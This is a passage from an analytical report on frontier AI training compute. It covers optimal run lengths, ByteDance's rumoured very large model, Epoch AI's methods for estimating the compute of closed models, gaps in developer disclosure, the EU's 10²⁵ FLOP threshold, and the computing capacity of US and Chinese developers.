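Setting the derivative with respect to *S* to zero gives *T* − *S* = 1/*g*. The best length is therefore one divided by the growth rate, whatever the deadline.

With better hardware alone, *g* is 0.281 a year and the best length for a run is about three and a half years, longer than anyone trains. Other kinds of progress shorten it. In Epoch AI's updated estimate, better algorithms make training 3 times as efficient each year, and hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Together they give about a fourfold gain each year, or a *g* of 1.4, so the best length is 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months, with a 90 percent range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. One scenario in the original analysis, which combined better hardware with growing budgets, gave 9.1 months.

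A developer that delays the start of a 12-month run by one month loses a twelfth of its training time, or 8 percent, but starts with methods and chips that are 12 percent more efficient, so it ends up about 3 percent ahead. With a six-month run, the same delay loses a sixth of the training time, and the developer ends up 6 percent behind.

If training times kept growing at the same rate, they would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, although Epoch AI's range for that date is August 2025 to September 2029. On the same trend, a frontier model released in December 2026 would take about seven and a half months to train, somewhat longer than the "three to six months" in the ByteDance story. But the trend is fitted to a few dozen models, and V3 took less than two months to train.

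The model behind the limit is simple, and developers may not plan this way. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, argues that two of the model's assumptions are false. Past runs were shorter than all but the tightest of Epoch AI's limits, but according to the post, the data don't show that developers choose a run's length by this calculation. Epoch AI concedes that a developer can add newly bought chips partway through a run, which weakens the case for waiting. Nine months is best read as a rough point after which more training time adds little. A developer can still train for a year if it has no better use for the chips.

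Once longer runs are no longer worthwhile, a developer that wants more compute has to use more chips at once. As more chips work on the same model, they have to exchange more data per second, and at some point the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* examines this limit for runs of around 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 80 times the upper end of the range for ByteDance's model, so the limit is unlikely to be holding the company back.

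Developers can also spread a run over several clusters, which Epoch AI lists as a way to keep making runs larger. Each site can train its own copy of the model on different text, and the sites then combine their corrections. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, one full set of corrections at 2 bytes each is 20 terabytes, which would take 16 seconds to send over a link carrying 10 terabits per second. Sites that exchanged corrections after every batch would need very fast links or a way to keep computing during the transfer. For a company that can't get enough chips into one data center, splitting the run may still be better than making it longer.

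### From the start of pre-training to a release

The formula covers only the time the chips spend on the main run, and developers do a lot of other work before and after it. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was about 12 percent at Z.ai and about 23 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

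Pre-training itself has several stages. Wan and colleagues describe five:

- a warmup, in which a small run on text tests changes to the method
- the main run on a broad collection of text
- a stage with more science, code and mathematics, or with images
- a stage with longer and longer texts, for example from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens
- an optional final stage on selected data.

The warmup makes "has begun pre-training" ambiguous. Someone who counts the warmup as pre-training could truthfully say that pre-training had started weeks before the main run. The Financial Times's sources may have counted it this way.

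Large runs also stop often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, hardware failed roughly every 2.78 hours, according to Wan and colleagues. If failures grow in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 50,000 would have one about every 55 minutes. In 2023, a ByteDance run on more than 10,000 chips was restarted over 100 times in several weeks. A smaller job on 1,000 chips went through 28 separate runs in ten days, partly because the engineers stopped it to change the code.

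ByteDance loses a minute or two when a broken chip produces an error message. A chip that keeps running but returns wrong numbers takes much longer to find, and in one case the engineers needed more than eight hours of tests to locate the machines responsible. Long runs also get harder toward the end. ByteDance's clusters failed more often as the months went by, and the first use of a new feature for long texts caused several failures in the code.

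But failures explain very little of the time between the start of training and a model's release. ByteDance's system kept the three-month job on 9,600 chips productive up to 97 percent of the time, and the figure for its 2023 system was over 90 percent. At those rates, 90 days of training take 93 to 100 calendar days. The more serious delays come when a developer decides that the model isn't good enough and changes the data, the method or the plan.

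Post-training can be very short or very long. For V3, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000 H800-hours, or about two and a half days on the full cluster. The rest of post-training took 5,000 hours, equivalent to about two and a half hours on the full cluster. It was this short partly because DeepSeek could distill reasoning ability from another model it had, R1. ByteDance has ruled out distilling from other companies' models, and it wants its next models to use tools and work through long tasks, so it has to create the tasks and check the results itself. This takes calendar time that the formula doesn't cover.

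Safety tests take additional time. In October 2026 Seed became the first large Chinese AI laboratory with a separate safety and alignment department, for which it hired about ten core researchers, according to ITHome's *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似Meta Muse的AI助手* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. Nothing public shows how long Seed's tests take or whether the department can hold back a release.

xAI offers a warning about start dates. Grok 5 was still not out eight months after Musk listed the models that the company was training. Moonshot AI did the reverse with Kimi K3 and announced a finished model, so outsiders had no start date to count from at all.

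### ByteDance's run by December 2026

ByteDance had not released or formally announced the very large model by December 7, 2026, four months after the first reports. If the main run began in late July or early August, three to six months of pre-training would end between late October and early February, so the lack of a release or announcement doesn't indicate that the run has failed.

Most of the new information since August is about people and plans. Chen and Gao reported that Xiang Liang, the head of Seed's foundation team, would lead the project with Shen Ke, who is responsible for pre-training data. A Liang Xiang, very probably the same person, co-authored the 2024 and 2025 papers on ByteDance's training system, so the company has probably put someone in charge who knows how runs on 10,000 chips go wrong.

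In mid-November, Yicai's Chinese-language site wrote that Seed was pre-training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters. This was probably a repeat of the Financial Times story from August, so it doesn't confirm that the run was still going. Yicai attributed the claim to foreign media, and an ITHome article from the day before attributed the same claim to the Financial Times story.

Both articles also reported that ByteDance's co-founder Zhang Yiming told an internal meeting that the company would not catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic before 2029 or 2030. He named data as a main weakness. In ITHome's version, Seed's pre-training data is several orders of magnitude smaller than that of the leading US companies. That can't be right if the US companies' data comes to the 200 trillion tokens that Zhu mentioned. Two orders of magnitude less would be 2 trillion, a seventh of what DeepSeek used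 for V3 in 2024. The gap of "several times" that Zhu gave is more believable. If ByteDance is still collecting data, it may wait for better text before it finishes the run, which could then take longer than the chips alone would require.

In his December talk, Zhu gave no date for Seed's larger next model, but he said the prediction error of Seed's internal models had fallen fairly quickly during the year. This would fit either a big run that is well under way or one that has only reached trials.

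The best-documented delay is that of Doubao 2.2, the next version of ByteDance's main language model, which the company had planned to release in August. At the end of that month, TMTPost's *独家｜字节豆包2.2推迟发布，Coding疯狂补课* (2026) cited several people close to ByteDance who said it had postponed the release to allow fuller pre-training and post-training, mainly to improve programming and tool use. More than three months later, the model had still not been released, according to TMTPost's *豆包死磕“10万亿”* (2026), although ByteDance had upgraded the older Doubao 2.1 Pro in September.

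Doubao 2.2 is separate from the 10-trillion-parameter model, so its delay doesn't show that the larger run is late. One of TMTPost's sources described it as an interim model that Seed needs because the very large one isn't ready. But the two projects compete for the same researchers and probably for the same chips, so trouble with one could slow the other. When Doubao 2.2 fell short, ByteDance kept training it past the planned release month, even though rivals were releasing new models every few weeks. ByteDance is likely to be at least as patient with the larger model, which it hopes will put it ahead, and LatePost warned from the beginning that the company might never release it.

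## Estimating training compute when the developer discloses little

Most of the training-compute figures cited for GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are outside estimates, and many come from Epoch AI's database of more than 3,500 models. If a developer states a figure, Epoch AI copies it, as it did with the 10²⁵ FLOP given in Inflection-2's announcement. Even a rough figure is useful, and *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, asks for only one significant figure, such as 5 × 10²⁵. The leading US developers rarely give even that, so Epoch AI estimates compute from whatever else is public, using the methods described in its database documentation, *Estimation*.

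### Chips and training time

One method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed and the utilization. OpenAI wrote in 2020 that its image model iGPT-L took "roughly 2500 V100-days". The V100 is an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 16-bit numbers and reached 30 percent utilization, which gives

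2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The assumed utilization can't be far off, because large runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent. The number format can matter more. For MedBERT, a medical model trained on one V100 GPU for a week, the missing details about numerical precision could change the compute estimate fourfold.

Outsiders usually have to estimate a frontier model's chip-days as well. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. Epoch based this on xAI's statements about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much larger the Grok 4 run was. It calls xAI's statements "often vague" and says the uncertainty is significant.

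The database lists 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4. Together with the 246 million hours, that implies 57 percent utilization at the chip's 16-bit peak, which is above the typical range. xAI may have done part of the training in faster 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the two figures may be wrong. At 35 percent utilization, the same hours would give 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Evidence for the cluster's size includes satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. At 35 percent utilization, those ranges would give a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

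### Parameters, tokens and cost

When it has enough information, Epoch AI prefers to estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, because this doesn't require guessing hardware utilization. The method works well for open-weight models. Epoch's database lists 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which match the results calculated earlier from the developers' reports.

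Some closed models have such estimates too. Epoch AI's list from around mid-2025 gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, calculated from its parameter count and dataset size. The most likely range for ByteDance's new model, 4 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be about two to five times as much.

Analysts can also estimate compute from a training cost, if the developer discloses one. In March 2025 Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a message on Willison's blog (2025). At $2 per H100-hour and 35 percent utilization, $30 million buys about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI interpreted Anthropic's comments as implying between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and recorded 3.4 × 10²⁵ as its estimate. The comments are useful mainly because they rule out a much larger run.

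### Benchmark scores

If a developer reveals almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each available benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the amount of compute at which each curve reaches the model's score and takes the median of these estimates. Newer models perform better for the same amount of compute, so Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

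Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose training compute was known and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Qwen-2 the method gave 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the true 3.0 × 10²⁴. For DeepSeek-V2 it gave 4.6 times the true figure, probably because the model was unusually efficient and the method counted that efficiency as extra compute.

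The 2025 list used benchmark scores to estimate training compute for Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and apparently for GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP). Epoch AI has since raised the GPT-4.5 estimate to 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about six times the earlier figure. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes GPT-4.5 as a tenfold increase in pre-training over GPT-4. Given Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a tenfold increase would put GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than three times the old figure and just over half the new one.

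Benchmark-based compute estimates become circular when analysts use them to explain performance. Suppose a closed model scores 70 percent on a test, and the curve of scores against compute reaches 70 percent at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If an analyst plots the model using that estimate, it will fall exactly on the curve because the estimate came from the curve. With enough such models, compute will seem to predict scores almost perfectly. If the developer had better data and needed only 10²⁵ FLOP, the chart would not show this threefold gain in efficiency.

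The same mistake is easy to make when comparing countries. If analysts infer from a US model's higher scores that it used three times the compute of a Chinese one, they can't then use the extra compute to explain those scores. Epoch AI says analyses of benchmarks and compute should exclude estimates inferred from benchmark scores, and the database has a field for filtering them out.

Epoch AI doesn't use the method for models that reason at length before answering. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.7 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6. But Epoch AI's 2026 table of these scores lists R1's training compute as less than 1 percent of GPT-4.5's. Similarly, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Grok 4 scores 147.1, though GPT-5 has about an eighth of Grok 4's estimated compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models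 gone?* reports that some people suspect xAI, Grok 4's developer, lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods.

### What the precision labels mean

Epoch AI now gives its records one of three labels, which stand for 90 percent intervals:

- Confident: within a factor of 3 in either direction
- Likely: within a factor of 10
- Speculative: within a factor of about 31

The 2025 list instead used the labels "high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative". The table compares its entries with those from 2026. The last column gives the current label for the newer estimate.

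| Model | 2025 list (FLOP) | 2026 table (FLOP) | Range implied by the 2026 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | not yet listed | 5.0 × 10²⁶, speculative | 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵, low-precision | 3.8 × 10²⁶, likely | 3.8 × 10²⁵ to 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶, high-precision | 3.5 × 10²⁶, likely | 3.5 × 10²⁵ to 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| GPT-5 | not yet listed | 6.6 × 10²⁵, speculative | 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
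| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵, low-precision | 3.3 × 10²⁵, likely | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶, speculative | no figure | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10²⁵, low-precision | no figure | – |
| GPT-4.1 | no figure, speculative | no figure | – |

For GPT-4.1, the label "speculative" applied only to the judgment that OpenAI had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train the model. Epoch AI reasoned that the model performed better than GPT-4.5 and that OpenAI had more hardware by then. The performance argument now looks weak because the two models' ECI scores are almost identical, at 137.5 and 137.6.

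The ranges in the last column can be too wide because each record has a single label for compute, parameters and dataset size, based on whichever is least certain. For example, the range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet extends to 3.3 × 10²⁶, although Anthropic has said the model was below 10²⁶. Even so, these estimates don't show whether Grok 4 took more compute than GPT-4.5.

In the 2026 table, Claude Fable 5 has the label "confident" but no compute figure, so the label must refer to something else in the record.

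### The largest known run

Epoch AI names Grok 4 as the largest known training run in an undated research summary that includes polling data from July 2026. None of the ten latest headlines in its *Data Insights*, dated mid-September to December 3, reports a larger one. Grok 4 therefore appears to have remained the largest known run for almost a year and a half, but mainly because estimates for newer models are missing.

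The 2026 table has no compute figure for at least 19 US models released that year, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found the same pattern in a sample of 62 models up to August 12. All 35 open-weight models had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed models did not, including every closed model from 2026. Costa chose the sample for an analysis of compute and ability, so the shares may not hold for all models.

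Some people have guessed at the figures developers don't disclose. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article about Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He speculates that Anthropic trained the model, which it announced in April 2026, with around 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4. At 35 percent utilization, that would take about 370,000 H100s for 90 days. Greenblatt based the figure on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, so it depends on how much of that went into one model. A company that uses much of its compute for experiments and serving customers could have enough chips for such a run without ever doing one.

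### Reinforcement learning and other compute outside pre-training

Until about September 2024, leaving out post-training hardly affected an estimate. Developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Then OpenAI and others began using much more reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

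Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give similar performance after $20 million of pre-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark, but it would explain how GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5, which very likely used more compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the techniques to a larger model because that would have taken more time, experiments and training tasks than it could manage while competing with Anthropic and others.

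Entries for open-weight models in the 2026 table suggest that post-training has grown quickly. DeepSeek built R1 by post-training V3, and total training compute rises from 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 to 3.5 × 10²⁴ for the first R1 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for the May 2025 version. The table lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 at 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, at 4.2 × 10²⁴, or 40 percent more.

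But the totals don't all seem to cover the same stages of training. The 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 matches what the usual rule gives for pre-training alone, with 32 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens. The figure for V4-Pro also matches its pre-training. The K2 Thinking total may therefore include reinforcement learning that the K2.5 total leaves out, which would make the two hard to compare. Epoch AI has a separate column for fine-tuning compute, but developers rarely publish enough to fill it.

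Counting tokens doesn't work well for reinforcement learning either. A model may generate many attempts at a problem, and the developer may train on only some of them. Since generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on one, an outsider would need to know how many tokens the model generated and how many the developer trained it on.

Chip time is also a poor guide to compute, because chips do fewer useful operations per hour during reinforcement learning. If utilization is 35 percent in pre-training and 10 percent in reinforcement learning, a chip does 3.5 times as many operations per hour in pre-training. xAI's launch slides for Grok 4 suggested that the company had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, but it is unclear whether this meant chip time or operations. If xAI had split the estimated 246 million H100-hours evenly between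 the two stages at those utilization rates, the total would be 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁶.

Estimators also have to decide which compute to count. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on disclosure, has separate questions about the compute used for the final training run and all the compute used to build a model, including experiments. For example, GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total with experiments was probably larger, since OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. When a developer trains a small model on text generated by a large one, it is also unclear whether to count the large model's training compute in the small model's total.

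### Fivefold growth a year

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated on November 5, 2026. At fivefold a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months.

The trend describes the models that used the most compute, which often aren't the best ones. At fivefold growth a year, compute would increase by a factor of 56 in two and a half years. But according to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times its compute. Applying the trend to the best models would therefore have badly overestimated their compute over that period.

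If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing at the same rate after Grok 4, it would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, ten times Grok 4's total. No published estimate for a specific model is close to that. Either developers have slowed down, perhaps because reinforcement learning gave them better returns, or they have disclosed too little about much larger runs to estimate them. The trend is therefore good evidence about growth up to 2025, but mostly an extrapolation for 2026.

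Leaving out models with undisclosed compute would distort the trend. A plot of only the 2026 models with known compute would include V4-Pro, which used about a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute, but none of the leading US models, so frontier training runs would appear to have shrunk. Costa warns against treating such gaps as random, because whether a figure exists depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open.

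Gaps in disclosure also make old forecasts hard to check. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Only a few models, including Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, have a published estimate above that level, so any of the three scenarios could still be right.

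### The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, but not to publish it. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Regulators can also request the developer's technical documentation, which must include the compute used. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes the periodic reports under the EU's Code of Practice as private too, like those under new laws in California and New York.

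The obligations took effect in August 2025, and there is no sign that they have made public the compute of any leading closed US model. Costa's audit covered the following year and found no estimate for any closed 2026 model in its sample. Epoch AI compiled its 2025 list of 33 models above the threshold by searching recent releases and leaderboards and making its own compute estimates, not from EU notifications. It found another 22 models that might be above the threshold.

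The Act's preamble also counts more compute than most outside estimates do, because it includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. V4-Pro's pre-training, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is only 3 percent below the threshold, so post-training could easily have pushed the total over. If the likely range is right, pre-training alone would put ByteDance's new model at four to twelve times the threshold. ByteDance would then have to notify the Commission before offering the model in the EU, but it could still keep the figure from the public.

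## Comparing the computing capacity of Chinese and US developers

A developer can keep a closed model's parameter count secret more easily than it can hide a data center. Tens of thousands of AI chips need a large power supply and rows of cooling units that show up in satellite photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats such photographs as independent verification of sites with incomplete public information. The companies that make, own and rent out the chips also report sales and spending to investors.

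Computing capacity is also more closely tied to the size of a training run than parameter count is. A developer's chips limit how many operations it can perform in a month, whereas training a model with 10 trillion total parameters could take anywhere from 2 × 10²⁵ to more than 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Capacity figures can still mislead. Companies often use chips they don't own, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, so a data center in Malaysia may be training a Chinese model. Smuggled chips don't appear in the buyer's accounts. Developers also use much of their capacity to serve customers, which took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

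Most comparisons use H100-equivalents, which count chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to an Nvidia H100. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76. The unit doesn't account for memory, networking or software, so it probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, whose software is less mature than Nvidia's.

### Five US developers at the end of 2025

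The best estimates for individual developers come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover the compute used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
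| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure has the firmest basis because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power to chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A megawatt of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix, which gives about 920 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the whole fleet, or 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million, close to the power-based estimate.

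The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power. OpenAI had an obvious interest in understating its rival's capacity, but the figure may be too high, because it is about 75 percent of OpenAI's power while Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic could also have spent less because it added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip. Two Amazon sites that probably serve Anthropic account for 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic also rents Nvidia and Google chips, so a total of about a million H100-equivalents is plausible.

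The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips among the AI laboratories, advertising systems and cloud customers.

All five figures are now a year old. Epoch AI (2026) estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs from July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion, more than it reportedly paid for cloud computing in all of 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

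Epoch AI's estimates don't include any Chinese developer, and no comparable public figure exists for ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. The evidence on China covers individual sites, chip production and the country as a whole.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images. Cottier and Bye measured the cooling units on the buildings and calculated how much heat they could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts. Three of the four appeared to be running, based on signs such as moving fans and what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower.

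The images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 1.11 million in August, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Horinger had about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. In early November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million, which would reduce that figure to about 5 percent.

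Horinger is closer to Colossus 2 in power use than in compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the three working buildings at 170 megawatts, after allowing for partly empty racks, compared with 946 megawatts for Colossus 2 in August. Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its compute, because Nvidia's newer chips do about two and a half times as much arithmetic per megawatt. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2027 and Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028.

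Neither site's capacity belongs to a single developer. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI, and Horinger probably serves many customers. Cottier and Bye also found two other Chinese sites that may match or slightly exceed Horinger, so Horinger's 7 percent doesn't measure the gap between the countries.

Horinger's capacity would still be enough to train the ByteDance model. At 30 percent utilization, 81,000 H100-equivalents would finish an uninterrupted run of 4 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 19 to 58 days.

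### Huawei's production compared with Nvidia's

A September 2026 report by Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are far faster, so the estimated gap in compute is larger, at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. That puts Huawei's compute output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026, according to Feith.

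Memory is the main bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and Chinese factories make very little of it. Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's 2026 chips, the Ascend 950PR, to use slower memory. Another 430,000 would use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier. Only about 320,000 would be the Ascend 950DT, which has faster memory, and a quarter of those would depend on smuggled parts.

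The stockpile will probably run out this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. As the memory supply improves, slower processors become the bigger problem. Huawei's 950DT comes four years after the H100 began shipping but has about half its 8-bit speed. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

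These figures cover one company on each side, so they are a poor measure of the computing capacity Chinese developers can use. China has other chipmakers, and its developers also use Nvidia chips bought before the controls, smuggled in or rented abroad.

### China's total and the four developers

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count all of it.

| Source of the compute | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
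|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1.03 million | 0.6–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, worked backwards from the requirements of Chinese models, was also about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only within an order of magnitude. Its smuggling estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single alleged $2.6 billion scheme.

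China's total may well be higher now. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, that would be 1.0 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s and 1.8 million if all were GB200s. Both figures are at least twice ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling. Using them in place of that median would raise the national total to between 3.4 and 4.2 million H100-equivalents, which is still within ChinaTalk's range.

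The five US developers together had about 6.1 million at the end of 2025, more than twice ChinaTalk's figure for all companies, universities and government offices in China combined. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US as a whole has about nine times as much computing capacity as China.

For the four Chinese developers, there are only fragments.

ByteDance has described a training job on 9,600 chips and another on more than 10,000, but neither figure is its total number of chips. ChinaTalk says the largest uncertainty in its remote-access estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses through the US company Oracle. Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was considering $70 billion of capital spending for 2026, which gives a very loose upper limit on the computing capacity it could add. At Colossus 2's cost of about $32,000 per H100-equivalent,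 $70 billion would buy 2.2 million H100-equivalents. At Horinger's cost of about $79,000, it would buy 890,000, slightly more than Huawei's output for the year. ByteDance is therefore very unlikely to be able to spend that much on Chinese chips within a year.

Chan (2026) told a US congressional committee that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alibaba also designs its own chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba has sold 470,000 of them, but they are slow and add up to only about 70,500 H100-equivalents. The number of these chips that Alibaba's model developers use is unknown.

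DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said in a leaked investor call from July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips (Cunningham, 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*). Those chips are equivalent to 8,000 to 12,000 H100s, depending on the model, and DeepSeek also has an unknown number of Nvidia chips.

DeepSeek also plans a data center in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). The chips would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what Horinger has now. DeepSeek intends to use them to serve models. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says the site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028.

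There is no usable figure for Moonshot AI. It raised $3.5 billion in its latest funding round, and Cunningham thinks it still uses Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

### US export controls

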